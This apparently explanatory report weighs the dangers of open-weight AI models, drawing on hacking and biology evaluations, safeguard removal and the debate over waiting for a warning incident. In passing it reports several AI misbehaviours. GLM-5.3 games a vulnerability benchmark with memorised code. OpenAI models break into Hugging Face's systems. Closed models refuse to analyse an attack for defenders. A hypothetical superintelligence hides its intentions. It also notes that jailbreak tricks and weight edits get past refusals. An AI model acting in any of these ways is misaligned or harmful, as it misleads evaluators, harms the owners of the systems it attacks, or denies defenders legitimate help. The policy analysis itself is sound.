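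GLM-5.3 made Uren's argument much stronger. Anthropic found that the model built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, while Mythos Preview did so in 56. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and wants mandatory testing of such models, so it had reasons to stress the danger, but it said its results broadly matched CAISI's. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios, and the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

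As of August, CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag implies that the public can download something close to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April and once considered too dangerous to release widely. Epoch AI's estimate of six or seven months implies that open-weight models are only about as capable as frontier models were at the start of the year, before one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has observed. Anthropic's ExploitBench result supports CAISI's estimate, but it comes from a single benchmark, while Epoch AI combined several.

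### Biology and built-in safeguards

GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct. A model that confidently gives wrong instructions would therefore appear risky on this test, even though it might not help a terrorist.

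A better experiment gives some people the model and others only the internet. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, ran one with teams planning imaginary biological attacks. They reported in January 2024 that the teams with a language model did not produce significantly better plans. That result offers little reassurance now, because the models of 2023 were much weaker, but the method is still the right one. Until someone publishes a similar trial with a current open-weight model, it is a guess to call such models either harmless or a proven biological danger.

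Closed models have a practical advantage in limiting biological misuse, regardless of their capability, because their developers can monitor how people use them. Anthropic recently discovered that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and it banned and reported the accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that Anthropic could do this partly because it runs the system. Moonshot can't monitor what someone does with a copy of K3 on a private server.

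Developers train open-weight models to refuse some requests. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, and publicly known tricks for getting around its refusals often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused in ten tests that asked it to develop an exploit without stating a criminal purpose. People can also remove a model's safeguards once its weights are public, so CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

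Researchers are trying to build safeguards that still work after a model is published, for instance by removing dangerous knowledge from the model, but none has yet been proven to make a dangerous model safe to publish. Özcan and colleagues say critics have found that these methods either damage useful abilities or fail against determined users, but Özcan and colleagues think it is too early to give up on them.

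Few developers test with this in mind. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four evaluation practices suited to open weights and reviewed 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none. Z.ai did somewhat better in August, when it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's controls (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Since users can remove such controls, the delay may have been more useful as a warning to defenders.

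### Whether society would have time to react

The blogger Scott Alexander worries about AI taking over but argues against trying to ban open weights now. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on Astral Codex Ten, he estimates that open models lag closed ones by about six months. If an aligned closed model reaches each dangerous ability first, society has those months to see the danger and prepare.

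His argument about criminals relies more on politics. He thinks governments hate paying to prevent a disaster but react strongly, even excessively, after the first one. Hackers with open models might do billions of dollars of damage, but governments would then ban the models long before the internet collapsed. He notes that the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of biological incidents by non-state attackers is zero. He expects AI to make such attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and a small AI-assisted attack would be enough to cause a panic. Campaigning for a ban beforehand would use up political goodwill and probably fail. He makes an exception for a takeover by superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it was ready.

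Alexander himself says the best counterargument is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning. If attempts happen once every two years on average, and AI takes six months to go from doubling an attack's effect to multiplying it by a thousand, the chance of at least one attempt in those six months is only about 22 percent. Alexander replies that AI would probably make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly. If it tripled their frequency, the chance would rise to 53 percent, but there would still be no warning nearly half the time. He also expects hacking to alarm people first, which is his stronger reply because hacking attempts happen every day.

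A more serious problem is that a ban after the first attack would not remove the models people had already downloaded. If the model used in a small attack could also help with a much larger one, the larger danger would already be permanent when the small attack happened. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) similarly argues that the absence of a catastrophe is not evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear harm could have serious consequences.

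The events of 2026 give his theory of politics mixed support. Demands for regulation grew after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, as he would predict, but weeks later the White House left open-weight models out of its testing framework. The models involved in the break-in were closed, so this was not a direct test of his theory, but it suggests that a frightening incident won't automatically produce the right rule.

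Alexander makes a good case about hacking, where the damage is spread over many small incidents and victims can usually recover. The case is much weaker for biology, where the first warning could itself be the catastrophe.

### What defenders do with the time

AISI also treats the lag as time to prepare, and defenders have used some of it. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single Firefox release after examining the code with an early version of Mythos Preview, according to Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). Anthropic says that vetted defenders using the model have found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. These results show the value of giving defenders early access to a closed model, but they are not evidence for publishing weights.

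A fix helps only when users install it, and publishing one can help attackers. Mozilla makes its source code public, so anyone can read a security fix before the update reaches users. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. In Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026), experts predicted that over the next two to three years, attackers would start automating before defenders saw gains from AI. If they are right, many organisations may struggle to use a lag of four to seven months well, though a browser maker with automatic updates may manage.

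The best evidence that open models help defenders is still Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 in July, after closed models refused to analyse the attack. Clem Delangue, the company's chief executive, believes a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, director of the safety nonprofit SaferAI, calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue's claim fits companies with skilled security staff, such as his own, but Papadatos is probably right about most of the organisations that criminals attack.

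Open weights more clearly benefit researchers. AISI says that some safety research, including work by its own model transparency team, needs access to a model's weights. Open weights also make independent testing easier. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and ran them on its own servers. When it tested K3 before the weights were public, the way the model was hosted limited which tests it could run. Outsiders need the developer's cooperation to examine a closed model, which gives the developer more room to influence the result.

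Some of these benefits don't require releasing the weights publicly. A laboratory could give them to universities and security teams under contract, though the 2023 LLaMA leak shows how easily that can fail.

### What laboratory tests can't show about real harm

AISI's simulated networks have no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and the tests don't penalize a model for setting off an alarm. The attacker starts inside the network, and the designers made sure there is a route to the goal. K3's one success in ten therefore shows that it can take over small, weakly defended systems if someone gives it access, but not that it would succeed against a bank.

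A model may also do well on a test without using the skill being tested. The company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that in about 80 percent of the successful runs that the company examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. Comparing the altered program with a remembered original is much easier than finding a flaw in unfamiliar code. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so memorization doesn't necessarily distort the comparison between open and closed models, but it can make both look more dangerous than they are.

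Other limits make the tests understate the danger. A real attacker can try a thousand targets and needs only a few to be vulnerable, can combine several models, and can step in when a model gets stuck. A test that requires a model to do everything alone would miss much of this danger. In one of Anthropic's experiments, a researcher gave a smaller version of GLM-5.3 public information about two known browser flaws. With 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing, the model combined the flaws into a working exploit.

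No laboratory test measures how many people want to do harm, or how many of them would switch to an open model because a closed one refused. Those numbers determine the marginal risk as much as a model's ability does. Investigators could learn something from real attacks by recording which models the attackers used and what they could have done without them. Developers of closed models can supply part of that record from their logs, but the evidence for open-weight models will usually be on the attacker's own machine.
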